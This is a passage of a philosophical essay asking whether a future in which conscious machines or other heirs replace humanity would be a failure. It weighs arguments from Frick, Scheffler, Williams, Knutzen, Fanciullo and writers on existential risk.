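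The forest answer works only if humanity is a whole that lasts while its members come and go. Someone who thinks all that matters is having more of some valuable activity cannot give this answer. Owen Clifton, in work summarized by Queen's University, considers the view that we should postpone extinction to keep rational activity going. He objects that we have reason to make people rational, but no reason to create more people who would be rational. If we care only about reasoning, each new reasoner is one more instance of it, and we again face Lenman's question of why having more at once would not be better.

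Lenman's other example is jazz. Jazz is worth having, but nobody thinks it a pity that the sixteenth century had none, so it is unclear why a future century without jazz should be worse.

Frick's account has an answer to this, because a disposition to preserve things applies only to things that exist. A musician who loves jazz has a reason to teach it to her students, but she need not wish that people had played it in the sixteenth century, when there was no jazz to preserve. Similarly, we can have a reason to keep humanity going without thinking that it should have started earlier.

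This is convincing about the musician's reasons, but premise 4 is about how good a future is. Someone looking at the whole history of the universe can't preserve anything. They see a period with humans and long periods without, and Lenman can still ask why a longer human period would be better. Frick could say that if every generation had a reason to prevent something, then it is in one way bad that it happened. That seems reasonable, but it would show only that humanity's end was regrettable, and we can regret the end of something without thinking that everything afterwards has failed.

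### Bodies without capacities

Frick's list of capacities creates another difficulty. If humanity is worth preserving because humans can reason, make art and remember their history, then heirs who can do these things are worth preserving for the same reason. It may even seem that we should care about the capacities and not about who has them, in which case the argument for preserving humanity becomes an argument for the pattern-continuation view.

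At the end of his paper, Frick asks what the survival of humanity would consist in. Finneron-Burns reports that Frick offers no positive answer, but he does describe a case in which humans continue as separate generations, one after another. Each generation starts from scratch and never learns that there was a previous one. Frick says that the human species survives in this case but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not.

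Finneron-Burns adds three cases of her own. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves so few people, perhaps one man and one woman, that they can barely feed themselves and have children. They can never rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. People keep their human bodies but can no longer use complex language, write music or make discoveries. In Hell on Earth, everyone lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government.

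She considers a fifth case, in which people upload their minds to machines or conscious artificial minds replace us, and these beings go on doing science and enjoying their lives.

| Case | Members of *Homo sapiens* | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick's forgetful generations | Many | Knowledge of past people | Frick: much of humanity is lost |
| Last Man Standing | A few | Progress and flourishing | Finneron-Burns: humanity is extinct |
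| The Stupid Virus | Many | Reason and culture | Finneron-Burns: humanity is extinct |
| Hell on Earth | Many | Flourishing | Finneron-Burns: humanity is extinct |
| Uploads or artificial minds | None | Human bodies | Finneron-Burns: humanity is extinct |

The Stupid Virus is the most persuasive of these cases. Most people who dread human extinction would find little comfort in hearing that creatures with our DNA but without our intelligence would survive. Parfit described a view on which extinction would be so bad because it would prevent the greatest achievements in science, art and justice. The virus would also prevent these, so people who hold that view should think it as bad as extinction.

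The other two verdicts are more doubtful. If the last man and the last woman tell each other stories in the evening, it seems odd to say that humanity is already extinct, even if it has no future. And if everyone's life was wretched for a century and then improved, we would say that humanity had suffered terribly, not that it had been extinct and then returned. Flourishing may be part of what makes humanity worth preserving without being part of what humanity is. Finneron-Burns notices both possibilities in Frick's work and does not think he clearly chooses between them.

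The first four cases show at most that human bodies are not enough, not that they are unnecessary. Flour alone is not enough to make bread, but you still need it. A defender of the pattern-continuation view must also argue that the capacities would be enough without the bodies, which is what the fifth case is about.

Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's future, says his term "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we bring about. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. Bostrom and Shiller take a similar view. Finneron-Burns remarks that such writers seem concerned only about what humans have or could do, not about human extinction.

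She disagrees with them, since her definition of humanity requires human bodies. She concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This follows from her definition if she means that humanity is gone in both cases, but it is hard to believe if she means that the two futures are equally good. A galaxy full of happy, conscious machines seems much better than an empty one, however we define "humanity".

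Finneron-Burns admits that anyone who insists on human bodies has to explain why they matter, apart from what people do with them. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that it can matter *to us* whether humans or robots have these capacities, because we feel a kinship with our own kind, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. That may be a good reason for us, but it would not persuade the visitor from another galaxy, so it does not support the impartial objection to premise 4.

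Frick's forgetful generations make the human-survival view harder to defend. These people have human bodies and can presumably still reason, sing and fall in love, but they lack any connection with the people who came before them. The machines in the second test future, by contrast, grow up with our books, songs and family jokes. If the forgetful humans have lost much of what we mean by "humanity", then the machines have kept something important that those humans lack. Frick's case therefore suggests that part of what is valuable about humanity is an inheritance that could, in principle, pass to beings who are not human.

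### The original and the copy

Frick's argument need not lead to the pattern-continuation view, because what is valuable may be the thing itself rather than the features that make it valuable. A good copy has the same colours and composition that can make a painting valuable, but someone who loves the painting may still want to keep the original. Likewise, even if humanity is worth preserving because of its capacities, the proper response might be to preserve humanity itself and not just those capacities.

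Nebel discusses an ancient version of the alternative, Diotima's argument in Plato's *Symposium* that the beauty of one person is the same as the beauty of another, so we should love beauty itself instead of beautiful people. Cohen thought this was a mistake, and most people who have been in love will agree. If loving reason and art wherever they appear is like loving beauty itself, someone who values humanity can say that the pattern-continuation view is mistaken in the same way.

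This defence requires humanity to be a particular thing, like a painting or a forest. But Frick talks of "instances" in his reply to Lenman, which makes humanity sound more like a type of thing that could occur many times. If humanity is a type, then new beings with the right features could be another instance of it, and nothing irreplaceable would have to be lost. A defender of human survival should probably give up that part of the reply and rely on the comparison with a forest instead.

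A particular thing might be valuable because of its history. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass 2021) argues that even people who want to bring about as much value as possible can explain many of Cohen's examples this way. If a building's historical significance gives it final value, replacing it with a new and more beautiful building on the same site may result in less value overall. Humanity has a history that no successor can repeat. It was the first species on Earth to write and to build a spacecraft, and it produced Homer's poems, which the aliens in the third test future could not have written even if their own poems were better than ours.

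But a thing's history doesn't disappear when the thing does. It will always be true that humans wrote the *Iliad*. When someone burns an old letter, we lose the chance to hold the paper its author held. It is harder to say what would be similarly lost when the last human dies, especially if our heirs keep the *Iliad* and know who wrote it. A defender could say that a world should contain the beings who made its history as well as a record of what they did. But no one who fought at Troy or sang about it is alive today, and we don't usually think this makes the *Iliad* less valuable.

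Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, suggests a simpler explanation of why we want to keep particular things. We become attached to things that are part of our lives, and it hurts to lose them. This gives us a reason to prefer an object that someone is attached to over one that no one is. Attachment explains why a family keeps its battered kitchen table better than the idea that the table has final value. It also gives much less support to the objection to premise 4, because the people attached to humanity are mostly human, and in the million-year future they are all dead. Any attachments that remain are probably to the civilisation that replaced us.

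Treating humanity as a particular also brings back the question of how much it can change and still be humanity. Builders in Japan replace the main buildings of the Ise Grand Shrine every twenty years, and worshippers still regard it as the same ancient shrine. If humanity is like the shrine, the altered humans in the first test future may be humanity at a later stage, and even machines brought up on our culture might be. In that case, nothing valuable would have gone out of existence, and Cohen and Frick would have no loss to regret.

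To avoid this, a believer in human survival has to say that humanity is more like a painting, and cannot outlive the bodies that make it up. A painting's canvas matters because the artist's own hand put the paint there, and a copy has no such connection. Human bodies might matter because much of our life depends on having them, including eating together, holding our children and growing old. But the beings who live this way would not be exactly the members of *Homo sapiens*, since the altered humans might still do these things and some members of our species do few of them.

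Valuing humanity as a particular thing avoids the pattern-continuation view only if we can explain why that thing ends where the species does. Without that explanation, valuing it this way may give us reason to prefer an unbroken line of successors to unrelated aliens, but no reason to object if those successors aren't human.

### How much humanity would have to be worth

Even if humanity has final value of its own, premise 4 is false only if that value is so large that losing it would make the future a failure. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that we have no principled way to say how large it is. He opposes "additional value views", on which our reasons to prevent extinction come partly from the welfare of future people and partly from something else, such as humanity's final value. He prefers the view that only welfare matters.

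Fanciullo compares extinction with a series of possible futures, each differing from the next by a single life. The series runs from the best future, in which every life is barely worth living, to the worst, in which every life is barely *not* worth living. He expects people who hold additional value views to say that the first future is better than extinction and the last is worse. If so, humanity's survival stops being better than its extinction somewhere in the series.

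The difficulty is easier to see in a future of only 1,000 lives, each worth either +1 or −1. If 500 lives are good and 500 are bad, the total welfare is 0. If one of the good lives is bad instead, the total is −2. Fanciullo asks whether this slightly negative future is better than extinction. If it isn't, he argues, humanity's great value amounts to no more than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one. If it is, we have to say how many more lives must go bad before extinction becomes preferable. If humanity's value is 100, the limit is 550 bad lives, because 450 − 550 + 100 = 0. If it is 200, the limit is 600. Fanciullo sees no reason to choose one number over another.

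Someone might reply that the two sides are too different to compare exactly. We may think that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and that one more good paper by Einstein would not have changed this. Similarly, some futures in the series may be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Fanciullo answers that the last future is still supposed to be worse than extinction, so we would have to say where this rough equality stops, and any answer would again be arbitrary.

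Fanciullo grants that he has not shown these views to be false, since the limit may exist even if we cannot find it. We might add that people often weigh unlike things without an exchange rate. A nurse choosing between telling a patient the truth and sparing his feelings can see that some lies are too big and some truths too cruel, but she cannot say exactly where one consideration starts to outweigh the other. If her inability to find that point does not show that honesty is worthless, it is unclear why a similar inability should count so heavily against the value of humanity.

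The first part of his dilemma also overlooks the possibility that humanity's value depends on people's lives going well enough overall, but is very large whenever they do. Suppose a television quiz pays a million pounds to anyone who scores 50 points and nothing to anyone who scores 49. The last point decides whether a contestant wins the million, but that does not mean a million pounds is worth only one point. In *Human extinction and conditional value*, Fanciullo (2025) distinguishes "outright" from "conditional" value views and argues that many conditional views can avoid the recent attacks altogether, though he thinks they face a challenge of their own. A conditional view would suit Frick, who wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state.

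Still, Fanciullo's question is difficult for anyone who wants to use humanity's final value against the million-year verdict. In the futures that matter here, our heirs' lives are good, perhaps better than ours, and there may be a great many of them. Humanity would have to be worth so much, beyond the welfare of its members, that a world full of good lives fails without it. Neither Frick's argument nor Cohen's gives us a reason to think it is worth that much. Both give us a reason to preserve humanity, but one that other considerations can outweigh.

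Earlier extinctions suggest that the loss could be real without being so large. Neanderthals used fire, made tools, and in at least some cases seem to have cared for injured companions. They died out about forty thousand years ago. Their way of life was not quite like anything that came after it, and an impartial visitor who had known them would have had reason to cherish them and regret their disappearance. But the visitor would have been wrong to conclude that the rest of history was a failure because it belonged to us. Someone may object that our disappearance would be different because our capacities are greater than the Neanderthals' were, but heirs with greater capacities than ours could use the same argument to discount our disappearance.

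## Reasons that come from being human ourselves

A mother whose seven-year-old son is often sulky would not exchange him for a kinder and happier child, even if a magician could do it painlessly. She doesn't have to think that her son is better than the other child, or that the world contains more value with him in it. She expects the man next door to refuse the same offer for his own daughter. Philosophers call reasons like hers partial. A partial reason comes from your own relation to a thing, and people without that relation don't have it.

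People who think humanity should survive can argue from partiality against premise 4, the claim that humanity has no further value whose loss would make the future a failure. Frick thought that humanity has a value everyone should recognise, and anyone who has valuable things can share Cohen's bias towards those that already exist. An objection from partiality makes the weaker claim that we have a reason to want humanity to continue because it is ours. A visitor from another galaxy who feels no such reason is not making a mistake.

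The comparison with the mother is imperfect, because the magician would take away a boy who exists and wants to go on living. If humanity ends peacefully, nobody dies early. A closer comparison is a woman whose grown-up children decide not to have children. She enjoys the toddlers at the nursery across the road, but they are not the grandchildren she hoped for. She has lost something, although no one has died or done anything wrong. The partial objection succeeds only if all of us have a similar stake in people who do not exist yet.

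### A world without children

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, the lectures behind his book *Death and the Afterlife*, argues that we have a very large stake in the "afterlife", by which he means other people living on after we die. He first asks you to imagine that you will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Few people would dismiss this because they would already be dead, and few would add up the joy and suffering the asteroid would prevent to decide whether it was good news. Most would be horrified, but much of their horror would be for friends and children who were going to die young.

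To remove that complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has had a baby for more than twenty-five years, but everyone alive can still live to a normal age. In James's Britain, people lose interest in almost everything, including sex, and lavish attention on dolls and pets. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

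Some activities clearly depend on there being future people. A cancer researcher may spend her career on a cure she does not expect to see, for patients who have not been born, and much of her work loses its point if those patients will never exist. People who keep up a tradition or reform an institution also count on later generations. Scheffler suggests more tentatively that without a future for humanity, even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might be less rewarding, because we take for granted that a good life has a place in a chain of generations. But he thinks that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would probably keep much of its importance. Goals within a game, such as getting a hotel in Monopoly, might also keep their appeal, since they never mattered outside the game.

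Scheffler concludes that we are less selfish than we might think, because in some respects the arrival of strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will soon be dead, and we don't treat that as a catastrophe. In the infertile world, nobody dies any sooner and the only difference is that no new people are born, yet we would regard that as a catastrophe. Scheffler thinks people would still feel this way if well-programmed robots could look after the last generation in old age, so the fear of growing old without care doesn't fully explain the reaction.

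Scheffler also considers a drug that would make the last generation falsely believe that more people were coming. Most of us would not think taking it restored the point of the cancer researcher's work. We seem to think the value of what we do depends on whether people will actually come after us, though he accepts that we could be wrong.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, lists these reasons of interest alongside reasons of love, valuation and reciprocity. In her review of the book, Hilary Greaves says he offers them as an alternative to a broadly utilitarian account, on which we care about future people out of moral duty and sympathy. The reason of love is closest to the mother's. *On the love for humanity and future generations* (2025) defends a qualified version of it, arguing from our reactions to various possible futures that we have a direct concern for humanity,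 which the paper classes as love.

### Whether other heirs would do

In a footnote, Scheffler imagines that humans are about to disappear and that a new species of non-human persons will suddenly emerge on Earth. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what the new species was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good to us as our own survival. One reason is that we want what he calls a personalised relation to the future. We like to think that if we could come back, we would still feel at home, so that the future is "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

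This reason counts against his new species because that species does not come from us. The machines in the second test future grow up with our books, arguments and family jokes, and someone from today who came back might feel more at home with them than with the human beings of the year one million. Whether these machines could give our present activities the future they need depends on the activity.

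| What someone does now | What it needs from the future | Would conscious machines raised on our culture be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a cure for cancer | Patients with bodies that get cancer | No |
| Works towards a proof in number theory | Anyone who wants to understand it | Yes |
| Writes a novel about jealousy | Readers who can imagine being jealous | Perhaps |
| Teaches an old religion | Sincere believers | Depends on the religion |
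| Nurses a friend in pain | Nothing | The question does not arise |

The cancer researcher wanted people to be healthy, so it would not comfort her much if human cancer ended only because there were no people left.

For most of the other activities, it matters only that someone will take them up, human or not. So the argument from our present activities gives the human-survival view only limited support. Scheffler thinks we also want human beings to survive even though their values will change in ways we cannot anticipate and would not always welcome. That wish seems to be a kind of love rather than a result of our projects, though it is not obvious what the love is for.

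The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that we love humanity as a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings through its history, and not merely as a biological species. He points out that nearly all meaningful human activities depend on our biological limits, and that they might lose their value if we changed those limits too much. This is a reason to doubt that machines could inherit those meanings. A sprint record, for example, is exciting because it is so hard for humans to run that fast, and a machine that could cover the distance in a second would have little reason to care about the record.

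Crocker (2021) thinks we love humanity "just because we are of it", and that this love does not depend on any familiar connection. If scientists could clone people from Egyptian mummies, or from the bones of the very early *Homo sapiens* at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, Crocker sees no reason why this love should not extend to them. If that is right, a cloned child who knew nothing of our culture would be one of us, unlike a machine that knew all our songs. Many people probably care about both species and culture. They would want to look after the child, and they would also feel that something of ours had survived in the machine.

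### Trisel's doubts

In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) argues that people exaggerate how much we depend on future generations. He is responding to Ernest Partridge, who had claimed that our lives would be empty, bleak and pointless without the idea of posterity. Trisel replies that people can achieve most of their goals, such as graduating, marrying, travelling and writing books, within their own lifetimes. Extinction would disappoint a writer who wants to influence readers for thousands of years, but Trisel thinks this goal was unrealistic anyway. He compares wanting to leave an everlasting trace to trying to jump to the moon.

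Trisel thinks people go wrong by raising their standards without noticing. Tolstoy at first judged his efforts by whether he was making progress. Later he also wanted people to always remember what he had done, and since he could not have that, he decided that nothing was worth doing. Trisel imagines a father who learns that humanity will perish in two weeks and concludes that there is no point in rescuing his daughter, who is screaming in pain at the bottom of a well. The bystanders would be disgusted with him and would pull her out.

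Scheffler can agree about the girl, because he never thought the importance of relieving severe pain depended on posterity. He says we need humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after our deaths, but not forever. He discusses a scene in *Annie Hall* in which the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Most of us are not troubled by an end so far away, and Scheffler suspects we don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters.

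A simpler explanation is that Alvy's homework is worth doing even if everything ends. If so, some of it might be worth doing even if everything ended soon. Susan Wolf, who commented on the lectures, made a similar point and thought that people facing extinction might recover their sense that things matter. The date of the end does matter for cancer research, since a cure that people use for a million years does enormous good even if they eventually stop needing it. But it is much less clear that the value of a good dinner depends on future generations. No society has faced the infertile world, and a novelist's account of how people would behave there, however convincing, is weak evidence.

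Trisel also doubts that machines could satisfy someone who wants posterity to appreciate their work. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler had hoped that intelligent machines would carry human values into the remote future. Trisel answers that if we program machines to recite our writings and applaud, we are only applauding ourselves. That is true of machines that can do nothing else. But people are also taught what to appreciate, and a child brought up on Bach may still grow up to hate him. Our heirs' appreciation seems to be worth having if they could have disliked our work. Machines that could throw our novels away but read them for pleasure would meet that condition.

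Even if Scheffler is right about the infertile world, his argument has limited bearing on the million-year future. If humanity lasts another 900,000 years, we have all the posterity he says we need. Only the last few generations would suffer, and they would suffer before the period without humans begins. Good heirs might spare them some of this. In the first test future, where people alter their biology a little at a time, there is no last generation.

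### The human prejudice

Someone can be loyal to humanity without believing that their projects depend on it. Bernard Williams defended this loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. He rejected the idea that we may favour human beings only if they have some special importance in the universe. He thought the universe has no point of view, so human beings are neither important nor unimportant to it. They are important to us, which he found unsurprising because we are human.

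Critics call this attitude speciesism, a word the philosopher Peter Singer made famous. They argue that giving less weight to someone's interests because of their species is as arbitrary as doing so because of their race. Williams thought the two prejudices work differently. A racist asked to justify favoring someone rarely just says "he's white", and usually makes false claims about intelligence or character. But "she's a human being" can explain why you ran into a burning house to save a stranger, without any further theory.

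Williams also imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the universe would be better without us. He thought that if someone sided with the aliens, it would be fair to ask whose side they were on.

His contrast with racism is weaker than he suggests. Some racists do treat race as a reason in itself, and admitting it doesn't make them any better. But it doesn't follow that all loyalty to one's own kind is wrong, just as corrupt families don't show that parents shouldn't favour their children. Loyalty has limits, though. The mother may refuse to exchange her son, but she may not poison his classmates to make him top of the class. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify wanting humans to survive without justifying cruelty to conscious machines.

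Larry Page and Elon Musk had a version of this argument at Musk's 44th birthday celebration, and it apparently ended their friendship, according to a *Business Insider* report quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?*. When Page accused him of speciesism, Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", and added, with an expletive, that he liked humanity. He didn't deny the charge or name some talent that made humans superior, and Williams would have approved of that part of his answer.

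Scott Alexander, who retells the story, asks whether a Native American would have been racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He thinks that would be a very strange use of the word. But his objection, like his case for fighting the alien fleet, depends on people's rights. It doesn't apply if the last humans die peacefully, so someone who thinks humanity should survive has to rely on loyalty alone. Page could then accept Musk's love for humanity and still ask why digital minds who had harmed nobody should share his regret.

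Sigal Samuel makes an argument close to Williams's in her Vox article. She argues that value is always value to someone, and denies that it comes from "some cosmic vantage point". So when enthusiasts for machine successors say that we should make way for something more valuable, she asks to whom it would be more valuable.

Samuel's principle is a good reply to people who claim to know what the cosmos wants. Faggella told his guests in New York that they could tie their morals forever to 23 chromosomes or ask "the cosmic questions". If there is no cosmic vantage point, nobody can answer questions from there. But the principle also applies to humanity's heirs. If they are conscious, they are valuable to themselves, and their future has value to them. So Faggella can't call humanity obsolete on behalf of the universe, and nobody else can call a world without humans a failure on those grounds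 either.

Samuel doesn't want humanity to stay as it is, either. She points out that farming reshaped our jaws by changing our diet, and she doesn't expect human beings to look the same in a thousand or a million years. Someone with her view could be loyal to the altered humans of the first test future for a very long time, perhaps long after they had stopped being *Homo sapiens*.

### Unfinished business

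People might also want humanity to continue so that it can finish what it has started. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to make sense of the thought that important work would be left undone if we died out soon. Knutzen thinks we have only just begun. Our ancestors took about a million years to get from one kind of stone tool to the next, while modern science has gone from discovering cells to editing genes in a few centuries.

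Knutzen's argument depends on the difference between continuing an activity and completing it. We can go on making art indefinitely, but art has no obvious point of completion. After visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science, however, aims to understand nature systematically, and people can get closer to that goal. Knutzen calls the value of completing such a project, or getting closer to completing it, progress-value. He thinks that Scheffler's account mainly explains why we should preserve what we already have, and that a culture that stayed the same forever would largely satisfy it.

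Knutzen doesn't think every worthy goal gives us a reason to keep humanity going. We should make sure that nobody goes hungry, but we should not create more people to feed them. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, however, might be a reason to continue. He also argues that such discoveries have value beyond their contribution to welfare. If people in two futures were equally well off, but only one group found a unified theory of the physical forces, he thinks that group's future would be more meaningful.

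He compares humanity to a team in a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they never see. On his account, some future human beings carry the baton, but it doesn't matter which ones. This raises the question of whether the next runner has to be human.

Mozart died before finishing his Requiem, and his colleague Franz Xaver Süssmayr completed it. Süssmayr started from Mozart's manuscript and set out to finish that work, unlike the species that wrote *Hamlet* by coincidence. Intelligent machines could continue our physics in the same way, starting from what we know and trying to answer the questions we left open. The aliens in the third test future could not continue our physics, even if they arrived at the same equations, because they would be doing their own.

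A team can take on new members, which answers a possible objection that our team is *Homo sapiens*, so a machine that crossed the finish line would win for a different team. Many seventeenth-century men of science would have been surprised to find women among their successors, but those women continued their work.

Only humans can complete some of humanity's projects. If we are trying to learn to live at peace with one another, machines that live at peace among themselves would not achieve that for us. But Knutzen would probably count this mainly as a moral goal, and he thinks moral goals bear on how we should live if humanity continues but don't give us a reason to continue it.

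He also says that we can care about an achievement whether or not we contribute to it. If we care about scientific understanding that way, it is less clear why the aliens' physics would be any worse. To explain why *our* business needs finishing, he has to give some weight to where it started. Giving weight to origins makes the machines better successors than the aliens, but it doesn't make humans better than the machines.

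The value of finishing a project also has a limit, because once someone completes physics, nobody has this kind of reason to continue it. If our heirs in the year one million have lost interest in nature, the work remains unfinished, however happy they are. But humans could lose interest too, so unfinished business gives us more reason to want curious heirs than human ones. Knutzen offers it as only one of several reasons why extinction would be bad.

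### A failure for us

A future is a failure without qualification if it falls below a standard that anyone judging it should use, and a failure for a particular group if it disappoints what members of that group have reason to want from it. A priest of Jupiter in the year 300 had reason to want people to keep worshipping Jupiter, and within a few centuries hardly anyone did. The following thousand years were a failure for him in the respect he cared about most. A historian who called them a failure for that reason would be taking the priest's side.

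Partial reasons can show only that a future is a failure for us. The mother is right to refuse the exchange, but she can't expect strangers to agree that the world is better with her son than with the other child. Our heirs would also have partial reasons of their own to be glad that their world exists. If premise 4 is about failure in general, rather than failure for us, the partial objection doesn't refute it.

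Followers of Williams might say that every standard is somebody's, so a future can only fail by someone's standard. Premise 4 would then have to be a claim about failure for us, and the objection would be much stronger. It still wouldn't be decisive, because we want more from the future than the survival of our own kind. People are often pleased when strangers' children do well, and Williams counted caring about other animals among our human concerns. The woman without grandchildren can be sad about her own family and still be pleased that the nursery is full.

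The objection may also get weaker the further ahead we look. Most people care a lot about their children but hardly at all about who will be alive in the year 9000. Trisel quotes the economist Lester Thurow, responding to a speaker who had compared the Earth's history to a flight around the world. Thurow decided he didn't care whether humanity stayed on the plane for another eight feet or another three circuits.

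This indifference proves little by itself, because people also feel less for the victims of a distant famine, whose suffering is just as bad. But partial reasons depend on a relation, so they should weaken if the relation does. Parfit thought that we may owe nothing special to very distant cousins, and humans in the year one million would be far more distant from us than any cousin living now.

Crocker's love of the species would not fade in this way. A person cloned from 300,000-year-old bones would be as human as your neighbour, and so would one born a million years from now. But this love would have to stop where the species stops, and in the first test future it could not sensibly stop at any generation. Every child is almost exactly like its parents, and no parent would accept that their child was the first who didn't count.

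If we love a way of life instead, our love can weaken gradually as that way of life changes. It would weaken towards far-future humans as well as far-future machines, since a million years could make either unrecognisable to us. Partiality would then give us little reason to complain that our heirs were not human, or to be glad that they came from us. Hanson's loyalty to descendants would give us no more reason to favour them than loyalty to humanity would.

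## What would make a future a failure

A film can make a fortune, bore its audience and be unfaithful to the novel it was based on. Whether it failed depends on what we wanted from it. The same difficulty applies to Premise 5. Under Premise 5, a future in which valuable patterns continue meets the right standard of non-failure, but the premise does not specify that standard.

People who argue about humanity's future judge it by at least five different standards. The table applies each one to the same future, in which conscious machines brought up on our culture live well for a very long time after the last human has died.

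| Standard | A future fails if | Do the flourishing machines fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Emptiness | nothing of value exists in it | No |
| Net badness | it is worse than if nobody had existed | No, unless even happy lives are bad |
| Shortfall | most of the attainable value is lost | Depends on what was attainable |
| Defeat | it defeats the aims of those who came before | Depends on whose aims count |
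| Loss | something irreplaceable is gone | Yes |

The verdict goes from "no" to "yes" although nothing about the machines changes.

### Something of value, or more good than bad

The easiest standard for a future to meet is that it contain something of value. One contented snail would be enough, if a snail's contentment is worth anything. But meeting this standard could still matter a lot if the rest of the universe is empty. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) propose building artificial heirs in case humanity cannot be saved. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Guy Kahane, who measures a thing's importance by its share of the value in the domain it belongs to. If nobody else exists, life on Earth contributes all the value in the universe. Its end might then be the end of all value, but conscious heirs would prevent that.

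Premise 5 is true if emptiness is the right standard, since a future with valuable patterns contains something of value. But valuable patterns can also continue in a terrible world. Suppose our heirs include a thousand musicians, who play as well as anyone ever has, and a billion slaves, who live in misery to support them. The music is worth having and it comes from us, but most people would say it would be better if none of these beings existed. So if net badness is the right standard, premise 5 is false. A defender can repair it by requiring that lives in the future be good on the whole.

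How much of history we count also matters. Lavazza and Vilaça quote Peter Singer's view that if sentient beings exist only on Earth, how well the universe has gone depends entirely on how well their existence has gone. That includes the past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the happiness and suffering so far, including that of animals, adds up to −30. If everything ended today, the universe would have been better without sentient life. Heirs whose lives were worth 100 would bring the total to +70, so someone who thinks history has been bad on balance would have an extra reason to want them.

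Lavazza and Vilaça mention anti-natalists, such as David Benatar, who think that pain and suffering override the value of any possible life. If they are right, conscious machines would only add to the harm, even if they were happy. The best future would then be an empty one, which is a complete failure by the emptiness standard.

### How good the future could have been

People who study existential risk mostly use a version of the shortfall standard. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the two best-known definitions. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or drastic and lasting damage to its chances of developing in a desirable way.

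Neither definition requires human beings to survive, since Ord's "humanity" includes any new moral agents we bring about. Convergence Analysis considers, but decides against, defining the catastrophe as the loss of potential for value anywhere in the universe, which would change whose future counts.

| Whose potential matters | Machine heirs | A new species that evolves on Earth after us | Unrelated aliens |
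|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Count | Counts, if we take the words literally | Do not count |
| Humanity and the moral agents it gives rise to (Ord) | Count, if they are moral agents | Does not count | Do not count |
| Anything that could produce value | Count | Counts | Count |

Bostrom probably did not want the new species to count, since he wrote in 2009 that its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity or its "descendants", and accepts the odd result that an existential catastrophe might not be very bad if aliens would use our part of the universe as well as we would.

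Ord says that if humanity fails, an "upwards force" towards what is best or just will vanish from the world. This makes his definition stricter than it first seems. Humanity's heirs might be as happy as well-kept dogs and never wonder whether they are treating anyone badly. Their future would be much better than nothing, but they could not notice an injustice and put it right, so by Ord's definition humanity's potential would be gone.

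Bostrom's word "premature" also matters. If humanity lasted another 900,000 years and achieved everything it could, its end would not be premature and might not be a catastrophe under his definition, even if we left no heirs.

Both definitions depend on how much was possible, which may be a great deal. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes surviving (avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment) from flourishing (improving the future we get if we avoid them). To illustrate the difference, he supposes that we have an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if we do, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. He says these figures are close to his own views.

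- Removing all risk to survival would give us another 20 percentage points of chance of a future worth 10%. The gain is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best future's value.
- Making the future as good as possible, without making survival any likelier, would add the missing 90% in the 80% of cases where we survive. The gain is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

The second gain is 36 times the first, although MacAskill thinks it is probably harder to do anything about flourishing.

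On these figures, a future in which humans survive achieves a tenth of the attainable value. If losing most of that value makes a future a failure, we should expect a human future to fail too. Machine heirs who reached 20% would do twice as well and still fail. So people who want humanity to survive cannot easily use the shortfall standard to argue against machine heirs.

MacAskill is comparing problems to work on, so it helps to know how much better things could be. But that comparison is a harsh test of failure. A happy fifty-year marriage has not failed because a man the wife never met would have made her ten times happier. A shortfall looks more like failure when people could easily have avoided it. If a couple let their only quarrel spoil thirty years of their marriage when a five-minute conversation could have ended it, we might say that they had wasted something.

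It is less clear whether the machine future counts as one in which we survive. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which introduces the same series of essays, describes people trying to ensure that we are not permanently disempowered by "some valueless AIs". In MacAskill's calculations, surviving means avoiding a future of roughly zero value. Flourishing machines are not valueless, so by that measure we could "survive" with no humans left alive. This definition may make the calculations easier, but it is a strange use of the word.

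People who agree on how valuable each future would be can still disagree about whether there has been a shortfall. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define a catastrophe *ex post*, by how things turn out, or *ex ante*, by what an event does to our prospects. An *ex ante* definition can be based on the loss of potential or the loss of expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

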